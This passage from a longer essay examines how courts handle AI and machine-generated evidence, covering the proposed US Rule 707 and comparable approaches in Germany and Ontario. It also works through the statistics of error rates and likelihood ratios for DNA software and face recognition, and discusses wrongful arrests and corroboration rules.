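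English judges apply a looser standard, which requires expert evidence to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that criminal courts were admitting expert evidence too readily and recommended a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, and criminal judges instead received a list of factors to consider, such as the validity of the expert's methods and the margin of uncertainty in the results.

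### Output that arrives without an expert

Suppose a police clerk uploads a still from a security camera, and face-recognition software returns the defendant's name. If a specialist testifies about the match, Rule 702 applies and the judge must examine the software's reliability. If the clerk testifies, Rule 702 may not apply, because the clerk offers no opinion and only reports what appeared on the screen. The prosecutor might not even need the clerk to testify, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result.

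That certificate authenticates the output, which requires much less than proving the system reliable. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find that the process is accurate. With expert testimony, the judge must personally find that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. A party can therefore face a lower threshold by offering the output without an expert, and has more reason to do so when the software is weaker.

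According to Legal Theory Blog, Bellin's proposal would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and admit only those that the hearsay rules allow. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules preferred to extend the law on expert testimony.

### The 2025 proposal and its critics

The Committee had been studying AI evidence since 2023. In November 2024, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024), it agreed to develop a rule on machine-generated evidence, such as a program's conclusions about DNA samples, and another on deepfakes, which became draft Rule 901(c). It decided against amending Rule 702, partly because that rule had changed only the year before. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The Department of Justice, whose prosecutors would often offer such evidence, opposed publication.

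The 2025 text of proposed Rule 707 required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) equates those requirements with the *Daubert* standard. The text exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received no comments three months into the comment period. When the period closed in February 2026, it had more than 70 written comments and had held two public hearings.

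Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, whose suggestions seem to have been especially influential, proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her phrase comes closer to separating readings from judgments. A spreadsheet total, for example, is machine-generated, but few people would want a hearing about it.

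Others objected to borrowing Rule 702. One witness, whose written testimony appears in the January 15 hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. The witness wanted the Committee to take the time to write standards for machine opinions. But the same program's output would then have to meet different requirements depending on whether an expert presented it, and lawyers would choose whichever route was easier.

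Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market public-interest law firm, supported the aims of the proposal but warned that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The foundation and others feared that a rule on AI output offered without an expert would look like an invitation to offer it that way. Roth replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She is right that no clear rule now prevents this. But a cautious judge today might require an expert because the law is uncertain, and a rule that described another route would make it harder for the judge to do so.

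Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert to lay the foundation. Some wanted an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could replace the expert, or that future systems might be able to validate themselves, which would make an expert requirement obsolete. Another group wanted the party offering AI evidence to give advance notice.

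Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, wrote that the project met its most extensive opposition yet at the second hearing, but thought the criticism was constructive enough to improve the rule's chances. The criticism did improve the draft, but by the autumn the rule's chances looked worse.

### The redraft of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules settled on a new version, which it published in its report that month. The new version applies to a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert, again only where Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness. It lists the four requirements in full instead of referring to Rule 702.

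A prosecutor who wanted to use the Swiss driver's alerts to prove that he was drowsy would have to meet all four requirements. The prosecutor could easily show that the alerts could help the jury, because jurors cannot see the man's eyelids. Showing that the alerts rested on sufficient facts or data would be harder, because the car had discarded most of its sensor readings. A good validation study could establish that the detector's methods are reliable. The prosecutor would also have to show that those methods had been reliably applied to this driver on this journey, and the study would help with that only if it had included similar drivers and conditions. If the prosecutor offered the alerts only to show that the man had received a warning, the rule would probably not apply, because testifying that a chime sounded requires no expertise.

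The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, and the Committee's draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. This compromise responds to the concerns of both sides in the comments, but it has the odd result that the expert might appear only before the judge. Once the judge admitted the output, the party could present it to the jury without expert testimony.

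The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond. The draft sets no deadline. The notice requirement may be the most useful provision for a defendant, because finding someone who can examine a face-recognition system takes weeks, and a lawyer who first hears of the match at trial has no time to do so.

Under the draft note, judges would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether its training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. They would ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to the system, for example through a research license that is available in practice. Without such access, the vendor decides who can look for faults in its product. Finally, judges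 would consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

The definition of artificial intelligence comes from a 2020 federal statute. It covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A DNA program that calculates a likelihood ratio from a fixed statistical model makes predictions only in a loose sense and influences no environment, so a prosecutor could argue that the rule does not cover it. Yet DNA software was one of the examples that prompted the project. Roth's term, "computer-generated conclusions", would clearly have covered such software.

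### Whether courts need the rule yet

Some commenters told the Committee that there was no problem to solve and that it should wait to see how AI develops. The witness who wanted separate standards for machine opinions had found no case by January 2026 in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Bar Association also opposed the rule, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), because it thought the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Judges can also use Rule 403 to exclude evidence that would mislead a jury. If a rule is adopted early, a definition written for the systems of 2026 may fit those of 2030 badly.

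The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their argument is stronger, because the absence of reported cases proves little. A judge writes a ruling on reliability only if a lawyer objects, and the lawyer has no obvious rule to cite. Many defendants plead guilty before anyone examines the software. The search for generative AI conclusions also misses older systems that police already use, such as face recognition.

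In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, carried out for the Committee, only 15 of the 931 judges who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. That is a reason to wait on Rule 901(c), but the figure does not measure how often clerks testify about genuine face matches, which are not deepfakes.

The skeptics' strongest argument is that Rule 707 would have a limited effect. State courts try most American criminal cases, and federal rules do not bind them, although many states copy those rules. Rule 702 already applies when an expert testifies, so the new rule would change nothing in the many cases where a laboratory analyst presents a DNA program's results.

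In May the Committee decided to put the redraft before technology experts at its fall meeting instead of publishing it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defense lawyers, describes the October symposium as a discussion of whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed and, if so, how to keep them workable as technology changes. Lexvisio gives the date as October 15. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about fabricated evidence, and noted that few cases had come to light.

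Rule 707 remained a draft after the symposium. By early November, Law360 reported that the effort was bogged down by concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking, and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin wrote in an abstract posted on the day of the symposium that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the 2025 text, but the Committee has not formally dropped the redraft.

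Even if the Advisory Committee changed its mind, a rule would take years to take effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. Proposals normally go out for comment in August, for six months. The Advisory Committee, its parent committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must then approve the rule in turn, and Congress has until December 1 of the final year to block it. If the Committee published a redraft in August 2027, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

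### Acceptance in Germany, disclosure in Ontario

German courts, like courts that follow *Frye*, require experts to use methods their field generally accepts, but they apply the requirement at a different point in the trial. A *Frye* judge who finds no general acceptance keeps the evidence from the jury. A German panel has usually heard the expert already, and general acceptance determines whether it may adopt findings it cannot check itself.

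German courts sometimes do much more than count expert opinions. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice set minimum standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness is telling the truth. The expert must start from the hypothesis that the statement is false, and may abandon it only when the facts can no longer be reconciled with it. This is close to what *Daubert* requires of American judges, except that the German court set one standard for all such assessments.

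Scientific agreement is not always necessary either. In a 1995 case about toxic wood preservatives, the same court held that trial judges may find that a product caused an illness even if scientists dispute the mechanism, as long as the judges weigh all the evidence and the current state of research. By the same reasoning, a panel could rely on a detector that nobody can explain if there were strong evidence that it works.

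General acceptance is a poor guide to the reliability of proprietary systems under either country's law. Car makers keep secret how their drowsiness detectors work, so the people who know enough to accept or reject a particular one mostly work for the company that sells it. The New York court faced the same difficulty with the medical examiner's DNA program.

Ontario is trying a different approach that starts from disclosure. Its Civil Rules Committee first consulted in 2025 on a rule that would require parties offering AI-generated evidence to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and to show that its output was valid and reliable. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reported that one lawyers' group doubted the province needed new rules, so the argument over timing extends beyond Washington. The Law Commission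 of Ontario fully supported the proposed rules in *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), but objected in an addendum that the drafts ignored bias. The drafters had noted that bias is hard to detect, but the Commission did not consider that a reason to leave it out.

The revised proposals went to the province's attorney general in 2026. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports how the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, describes them. A court could require the party offering acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid and reliable. Addressing bias is now a priority, including both data-sampling bias and discrimination prohibited by human rights law. Undisclosed AI content would be presumed inadmissible. Lauwers expected the revised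 text in November.

The 2025 version, as reported, required disclosure, whereas the new one seems to leave it to the judge. The clearest example of what might be disclosed is the prompt, the instruction a user types into a system. Lauwers points out that an AI asked to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues will give a different answer from one asked to compare the employee's lack of productivity. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged. The rule would not force a party to hand them over, though a judge could exclude the output if the party refused.

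Ontario's approach avoids the American gap because the duty to support the evidence appears to depend on how the party produced it rather than on who presents it in court. But the approach covers only civil cases and doesn't settle how much proof of reliability is enough.

### What a clean test record can show

Under *Daubert*, judges consider the error rate, and the Rule 707 note refers to a "low rate of error". Neither specifies how many tests are needed to show that the rate is low. Suppose a manufacturer tells the court that its drowsiness detector monitored 300 different rested drivers and never raised a false alarm. That result would not prove that the error rate is zero.

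A fatigue detector that seldom gives false alarms will often get through 300 tests on rested drivers without one, so a clean record does not show that it never gives them. If the true false-alarm rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests of rested drivers all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. Statisticians conventionally reject an assumption if the observed result would have less than a 5 percent chance under it, so the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent.

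The general formula comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. For small p, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

With one false alarm in 300 tests, the upper limit on the false alarm rate rises to about 1.6 percent, and with two it rises to about 2.1 percent.

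The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a clean run of 300 would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this driver was drowsy, or that 95 percent of alerts are right.

The bound also applies only to the kind of error the tests could reveal. If half of the 300 drivers had been exhausted, the study would contain only 150 chances to observe a false alarm, and the upper limit on false alarms would be 2 percent. A company that reports a single accuracy figure for both groups hides that limit.

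Many impressive error rates are less certain than they appear because the tests behind them were not independent. Suppose the 300 tests were 30 trips by each of ten drivers. If false alarms depend mostly on the shape of a person's eyelids, the 30 trips by one driver are nearly the same test repeated, and the study has closer to ten independent observations. Ten tests without a false alarm support only the conclusion that the rate is below about 26 percent. DNA software raises the same issue on a larger scale. A laboratory can easily compare one mixture with the profiles of 30,000 people who did not contribute to it, but if the program misreads that kind of mixture, the error affects every comparison.

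### When the case differs from the tests

The formula assumes that the case in court is like a random draw from the pool of tests, which the arithmetic cannot establish. If the manufacturer tested its detector by day on drivers with wide-open eyes, even 30,000 clean results would not show how often it raises false alarms at night for a man with drooping eyelids.

Even honest random sampling does not remove the problem. If one driver in 200 has eyelids that always trigger a false alarm, and the detector never errs with anyone else, the overall false alarm rate is 0.5 percent. A random sample of 300 drivers has about a 22 percent chance of including nobody from this group. The manufacturer would then correctly report a rate below 1 percent, although the rate for drivers in the group is 100 percent. An accurate average can thus badly mislead a court about the person on trial, and a driver who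 ends up in court because of repeated alerts is more likely than most to belong to such a group.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported differences of this kind in face recognition. Many algorithms that compare two photographs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. An algorithm with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for one group could therefore have a rate of 1 in 100 for another. This is why the Rule 707 note would have judges ask about the population involved in the case.

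A program's reliability can depend on the sample it analyzes. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that DNA-mixture programs appeared reliable for mixtures of three people when the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA, and it called for more testing outside that range. In the federal gun-possession case against Daniel Gissantaner, prosecutors attributed to him only about 7 percent of the DNA in a three-person mixture, and the program reported a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. The useful evidence was how the program performed on mixtures with contributors as small as this one, because its record on larger contributions could not settle whether to admit the result.

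Software changes also create a mismatch, as in the imagined cross-examination of the BMW. A study of last year's version supports claims about this year's only if someone can show the changes did not affect the output.

Sometimes the parties can test the system under conditions closer to those of the case. A laboratory can prepare DNA mixtures in the same proportions as the stain. Engineers could have the accused driver, well rested, drive the same model of car on similar roads at the same hour. Thirty such trips without an alert would support a false-alarm rate for him below about 10 percent per trip, provided the car ran the same software as on the night of the collision.

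## How much weight an admitted output deserves

Suppose engineers carry out that retest, and the court accepts that the detector sounds on one in ten of this driver's trips when he is rested and eight in ten when he is drowsy. An alert is then eight times as probable if he was drowsy as if he was rested, so its likelihood ratio is 8. An output with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

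The ratio measures how far belief should move, so the result also depends on the starting point, which statisticians call the prior odds. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the update in one line:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence suggested a one-in-twenty chance that the driver was drowsy, the odds before the alert were 1 to 19. The alert multiplies them by eight, to 8 to 19, which is a probability of about 30 percent. If he had worked through the night and drowsiness was already as likely as not, the same alert would raise the probability to 89 percent.

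Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, did the same calculation for a laboratory report. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a suspect is the source of a stain, a match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should raise that to 99.6 percent. They also considered a suspect whom police found only by searching a databank of thousands of profiles, and set the prior odds at 1 to 1,000. The same match then brings the odds to even. A lawyer who tells the jury that this match leaves only one chance in a thousand that the defendant is innocent commits what statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of a match if he is not the source with the probability that he is not the source given the match.

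English courts do not want jurors to do this arithmetic. In 1996, after the defense in Denis Adams's rape trial had taken the jury through Bayes' theorem step by step, the Court of Appeal objected that jurors weigh evidence by common sense, not by formula. A German panel could include the calculation in its judgment but doesn't have to. The formula is useful even if nobody presents it in court, because it shows which facts a conclusion depends on.

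### Why doubt about the system caps its weight

A DNA program may report a likelihood ratio of one billion, calculated on the assumption that the program, the laboratory and everyone who handled the sample worked correctly. Let e be the probability that the system failed unnoticed on this sample, and q the probability that a failed system reports a match, regardless of who left the sample. Let s be the probability that a working system reports a match when the suspect is the source, and f the probability that it reports one when he is not.

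If the suspect is the source, a match can come about in two ways. Either the system worked and recognized him, which has probability (1 − e)s, or it failed and reported a match anyway, which has probability eq. If he is not the source, the corresponding probabilities are (1 − e)f and eq. Dividing one total by the other gives

likelihood ratio = ((1 − e)s + eq) / ((1 − e)f + eq)

If s is close to 1, f is one in a billion, e is one in a thousand and q is one half, the numerator is 0.9995 and the denominator is about 0.0005. The ratio is then about 2,000, not the reported one billion.

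The false-match rate f now has almost no effect on the answer, because the ratio is roughly 1/(eq) once f is much smaller than eq. A better statistical model that lowered f from one in a billion to one in a trillion would add almost nothing.

| Chance of an undetected failure (e) | Likelihood ratio after allowing for it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 20,000 |
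| 1 in 1 million | about 2 million |

The table keeps q at one half. If failures mostly produce a false "no match", the cap is less severe. With q at one in a hundred and e still at one in a thousand, the ratio rises to about 100,000. A party defending the evidence therefore has good reason to show how the system fails as well as how often.

The cap matters more when the rest of the case is weak. With prior odds of 2 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 2,000 still produces odds of 4,000 to 1. For the databank suspect, whose prior odds were 1 to 1,000, the reported ratio of a billion would have produced odds of a million to one, while a ratio of 2,000 produces odds of 2 to 1. That is a probability of 67 percent, which should not be enough to convict.

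Thompson, Taroni and Aitken reached the same result with a simpler formula that combines e and q into a single false-positive probability. They reported estimates of this probability for DNA laboratories ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which would cap the ratio at between 100 and 1,000. Those estimates are more than twenty years old, but some of the errors behind them had nothing to do with the quality of the science. The Philadelphia police laboratory once swapped the reference samples of a defendant and a victim, and so linked the defendant to stains that contained the victim's blood. Software can correctly analyze the sample it receives and still link the wrong person to the evidence if the laboratory has mixed up the samples.

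Usually nobody has measured e, and it takes about 3,000 independent tests without an error to support a figure of one in a thousand. Any value a court uses is therefore open to the objection that it is made up. But a court that leaves e out in effect sets it to zero, which everybody agrees is wrong. It is better to try several plausible values and see whether the verdict changes.

### When two programs disagree

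A disagreement between programs is one of the few signs of hidden failure that a court can observe. In 2016 New York prosecutors tried Oral Nicholas Hillary for the murder of a twelve-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips. Material from the boy's fingernails contained DNA from two people, about a hundred parts his to one part someone else's. *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, an account by the manufacturer of the program STRmix, reports that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favor of Hillary as the second contributor, with a cautious lower figure of 335,000.

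Cybergenetics, which makes the rival program TrueAllele, also examined the case. Its *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) maintains that a match required choosing some of the data subjectively, and that all the data together showed Hillary was not there. STRmix's maker replies that eleven genetic markers corresponded to Hillary's and none was left unexplained. Both companies sell software to laboratories, and neither has a reason to concede. The judge, Felix Catena, did not have to choose between their accounts. He found STRmix generally accepted but excluded its result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples. He then acquitted Hillary.

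In a later California case, the two programs favored the same conclusion but differed enormously on how strongly the evidence supported it. A man accused of possessing drugs asked for DNA tests on the packages. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compared the results for one package. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA to it than if he had, while TrueAllele gave figures from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to small differences in modeling, in the proportions each program assigned to the contributors, and in the threshold below which a laboratory ignores a signal as noise.

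Perlin (who runs Cybergenetics), Butt and Wilson (2023) attributed the difference to the threshold alone in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks in the data and STRmix only 24, and when they reran STRmix with lower thresholds, its answer moved close to TrueAllele's. They concluded that more data yields more information. But in their own figures, the ratio did not always rise with the number of peaks. STRmix gave a ratio of 30.5 million with 38 peaks but only 4.8 million with 54, and at the strictest setting it gave 3.35. Changing a single setting therefore moved the same program's answer on the same sample by a factor of about nine million.

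Nobody had to settle which figure was right, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant took a plea agreement. If the figures had implicated the defendant, the choice between 24 and a million might have decided the trial. The letter also quotes an error rate of one in 222 million for TrueAllele's result. TrueAllele derives that rate from its own statistical model, so it belongs with f in the formula above and doesn't help estimate e.

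Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, recommend running more than one program of similar quality as an extra check, particularly on samples with very little DNA. This is good advice, but the check is better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. If two programs disagree by a factor of a million, at least one figure is badly wrong, but programs that agree may both be wrong because they share an assumption or a contaminated sample.

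Mixtures raise a further difficulty because a likelihood ratio compares only two explanations. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) warn in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value* that a high ratio may not support the prosecution's claim. If an analyst compares "the suspect and one unknown person" with "two unknown people" when the stain came from three people, a high ratio may mean only that one wrong explanation fits the data better than the other.

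### What a hit in a face search is worth

The problem of prior odds is especially clear in face searches, because the search itself produces the suspect. Suppose police compare a picture of a thief with a gallery of one million photographs, and the software wrongly declares a match in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons. The search will produce about ten false matches. If the thief is in the gallery and the software finds him 95 percent of the time, it will also produce, on average, 0.95 correct matches. Without other evidence, each match then has only about a 9 percent chance of being correct.

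The likelihood ratio of such a hit is 0.95 divided by 0.00001, or 95,000, which sounds overwhelming. But each person in the gallery began with a one-in-a-million chance of being the thief, so the probability that a given hit is the thief is only about 8.7 percent. If there is an even chance that the thief is not in the gallery, that probability drops to about 4.5 percent.

Ordinary evidence can change this probability a lot. Suppose 2 percent of the people in the gallery live in the town where the theft took place, and locals commit 80 percent of such thefts. Living in the town then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which raises the probability that a local candidate is the thief from 9 percent to about 79 percent.

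An eyewitness may add much less than a court expects. Suppose a witness picks the real thief out of a photo lineup 70 percent of the time and an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which would raise the probability that the candidate is the thief to 40 percent. But the software selected this man because he looks like the person in the picture, and the witness is responding to the same resemblance. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability rises to only about 12 percent.

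### How accurate face recognition has become

The best systems are far better than the one in this example. By 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found that, with good portraits, the leading algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches, even in a gallery of 12 million people. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15 percent of searches, at a setting that gave a false hit in only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery. Accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, took first place in NIST's mugshot searches in August 2026 and cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent in a year.

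With error rates like NEC's, a hit is strong evidence. Even if the thief had only a one in a hundred chance of being in the gallery, a hit would be right about 91 percent of the time. A court that disregarded such a result because nobody can explain the network behind it would be rejecting better evidence than most eyewitnesses provide.

However, the low error rates in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Police searches often lack these conditions, as when the image is a still from a ceiling camera. NIST reported in 2019 that for at least 5 percent of images, the scores of true and false matches overlapped so much that a human had to decide.

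The search mode matters even more than the picture. NIST distinguishes identification, in which the software returns a candidate only if the score passes a threshold, from investigation, in which it returns the most similar faces however low they score. The figure of one false hit in a thousand searches applies to identification. In investigation mode, a search for somebody who is not in the gallery always puts a stranger at the top of the list. The top candidate therefore cannot be right more often than the culprit is in the gallery, however good the algorithm. A high score does not prove a match either, because, as NIST notes, strangers tend to score higher in larger galleries, which contain more people who look alike.

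To weigh a face match, a court needs to know how many photographs the police searched and which mode of the system they used. Without those facts, a report that the system returned the defendant's name could describe a match with a 99 percent chance of being correct or one with a 5 percent chance.

### Arrests on a match alone

In 2024, a Kentucky detective investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent check used face recognition to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the detective's own department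 already treated face matches only as leads.

Police in Florida arrested a man named Dillon for trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the match as the key evidence against his alibi, and counts more than a dozen such wrongful arrests in recent years. Dillon was later cleared. Jacksonville officers arrested another innocent man, and a court separated him from his daughter, as Payne (2026) describes in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, faults the Jacksonville police for treating candidate matches as grounds for arrest when they were only leads. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail over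 a match by police in North Dakota. The police had no other evidence, according to the complaint that McConvey (2026) describes in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

These cases do not yield an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches led police to the right person. They probably undercount the mistakes. Unlike Osorio, a man who was at home alone could not show where he had been, so his case would be less likely to come to light. The cases would also leave out defendants who pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

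The label that police put on a match can mislead judges too. In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, a detective got a search warrant after using Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs collected from the internet. Clearview's disclaimers describe its results as investigative leads, but the detective presented one to the judge as a positive identification, according to the defense lawyers Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues in *State v. Tolbert*. The trial court suppressed the evidence. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

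### Rules that require something more

Lawmakers and police departments have mostly responded with corroboration rules, which forbid acting on a match without other supporting evidence. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' model policy (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) treats such probable-cause requirements as one of the main types of state regulation. Maryland's statute requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. The European Union's AI Act will bar police from relying solely on a face search of recorded footage for any decision that harms someone legally.

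All of these rules govern the police. Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, argues that the American debate about such searches focuses too much on the constitutional law of search and seizure and neglects the safeguards that evidence law could offer. No general rule in American federal, English or German law prevents courts from convicting someone on machine output alone.

Some other kinds of proof do require corroboration. The US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction. In Scotland, the prosecution must prove every essential fact of a crime from two independent sources. In England, a court may not convict a driver of speeding solely on one witness's opinion that the car was going too fast, and a speed meter reading usually provides the corroboration.

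Free evaluation has no such floor, but German courts have still guided judges on how to weigh the numbers. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice held that a DNA match is only a statistical statement, so the trial court must still weigh all the other evidence. But by 2009, after laboratories had standardized their methods, the court accepted that a match on a sufficiently rare profile can by itself convince a judge that the defendant left the trace. The judge must still decide separately whether the defendant is guilty of the crime. The English Court of Appeal took a similar position in *R v Tsekiri* (2017), which concerned DNA on the door handle of a robbery victim's car. It declined to rule that such evidence can never be enough on its own, and told judges to consider matters such as whether there is an innocent explanation for the DNA and how easily the object could have been moved.

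This flexibility is an advantage, since a statute passed in 1992 might still forbid convictions on profiles that no expert now disputes. But it relies on the panel to ask how large the gallery was, and written reasons help only if someone insists that they cover the point. When a conviction depends on one witness's word against the defendant's, German appeal courts already require the trial court to discuss every circumstance that could affect the decision. They could also require any judgment that relies on a face search to state the size of the gallery, the threshold and what became of the other candidates. Juries in the United States give no reasons, so the case for requiring some other evidence is stronger there. The judge could enforce that rule by ordering an acquittal when the match is the only evidence.

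### The old arithmetic of proof

The classic objection to corroboration rules is that they bring back the fixed scale of proof that the French reformers abolished in 1791. Voltaire mocked the judges of Toulouse for adding up quarters and eighths of a proof. A corroboration rule likewise counts items of evidence regardless of their quality. Lord Carloway, the Scottish judge who reviewed his country's criminal procedure in 2011, recommended abolishing the corroboration requirement for much the same reason, though the government eventually dropped the plan.

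The second objection is more troubling. The legal historian John Langbein argued that the strictness of the old rules drove courts to torture. A modern corroboration requirement would create a milder version of the same pressure. A detective who must add something to a face match will look for the easiest evidence to get, usually a photo lineup. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches after a face search and a lineup in which a security contractor who had seen only the footage picked his photo. The city's 2024 settlement with him bars arrests based on a lineup that directly follows a face search.

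Several weak pieces of evidence can also convict an innocent person. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape on evidence that would have satisfied almost any corroboration rule: the young victim's identification, a microscopic comparison of hairs, and a DNA test. Eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. Later tests proved that the DNA result was a false positive, as Thompson, Taroni and Aitken recount, and he left prison in 1997.

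Defenders of a floor can answer the first complaint easily. Under the old law, two good witnesses in principle obliged the judge to convict. A corroboration rule never obliges anyone to convict and gives no piece of evidence a fixed value. It only sets a minimum of evidence below which the state may not punish. Robespierre made this distinction in the debates of 1791, when he proposed that courts should convict only if they had the proofs the law required and the judges were also convinced. The Assembly preferred to rely on the judges' free conviction alone.

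The formula for the cap gives a better reason than history does for requiring additional evidence. If a system has failed on a sample in a repeatable way, running it again will give the same wrong answer, so a second match leaves the ratio at about 2,000. Evidence with a different source of error multiplies the ratio. A receipt that puts the suspect near the scene, with a ratio of 50, would raise it from 2,000 to 100,000. What matters is that the additional evidence can go wrong separately from the system, not how many items there are. A rule drafted on that basis would have to say "independent", as Maryland's does, and would have to exclude lineups built around the software's candidate.

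Even a well-drafted rule requiring corroboration has drawbacks, and they differ between technologies. The rule best suits investigation-mode face searches, because a match by itself leaves a doubt that no improvement in the algorithm can remove. It also suits the drowsiness alerts, because the car kept too little data for anyone to estimate how likely they were to be wrong on that journey. It suits DNA from a single person less well. In an old rape case where the victim has died and the semen matches a databank profile, there may never be a second piece of evidence to satisfy the rule. But the DNA match can be rechecked in a way the alerts cannot, because the laboratory can test a fresh sample from the suspect and, if any of the stain remains, a second laboratory can repeat the whole analysis.

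## What has to be explained, and to whom

A driver who disputes his car's drowsiness alerts may want to know how the detector works, why it sounded on this journey and, if the court convicts him, why the judges believed it. Lawyers tend to call all of these "explanation", but the answers come from different people. The manufacturer can give him a system explanation by describing the sensors and the training data. An output explanation accounts for a single result, for example by showing that his half-closed eyelids set off the alarm and his steering played no part. Only the court can give judicial reasons, explaining to him and the appeal judges why it accepted the alerts as proof.

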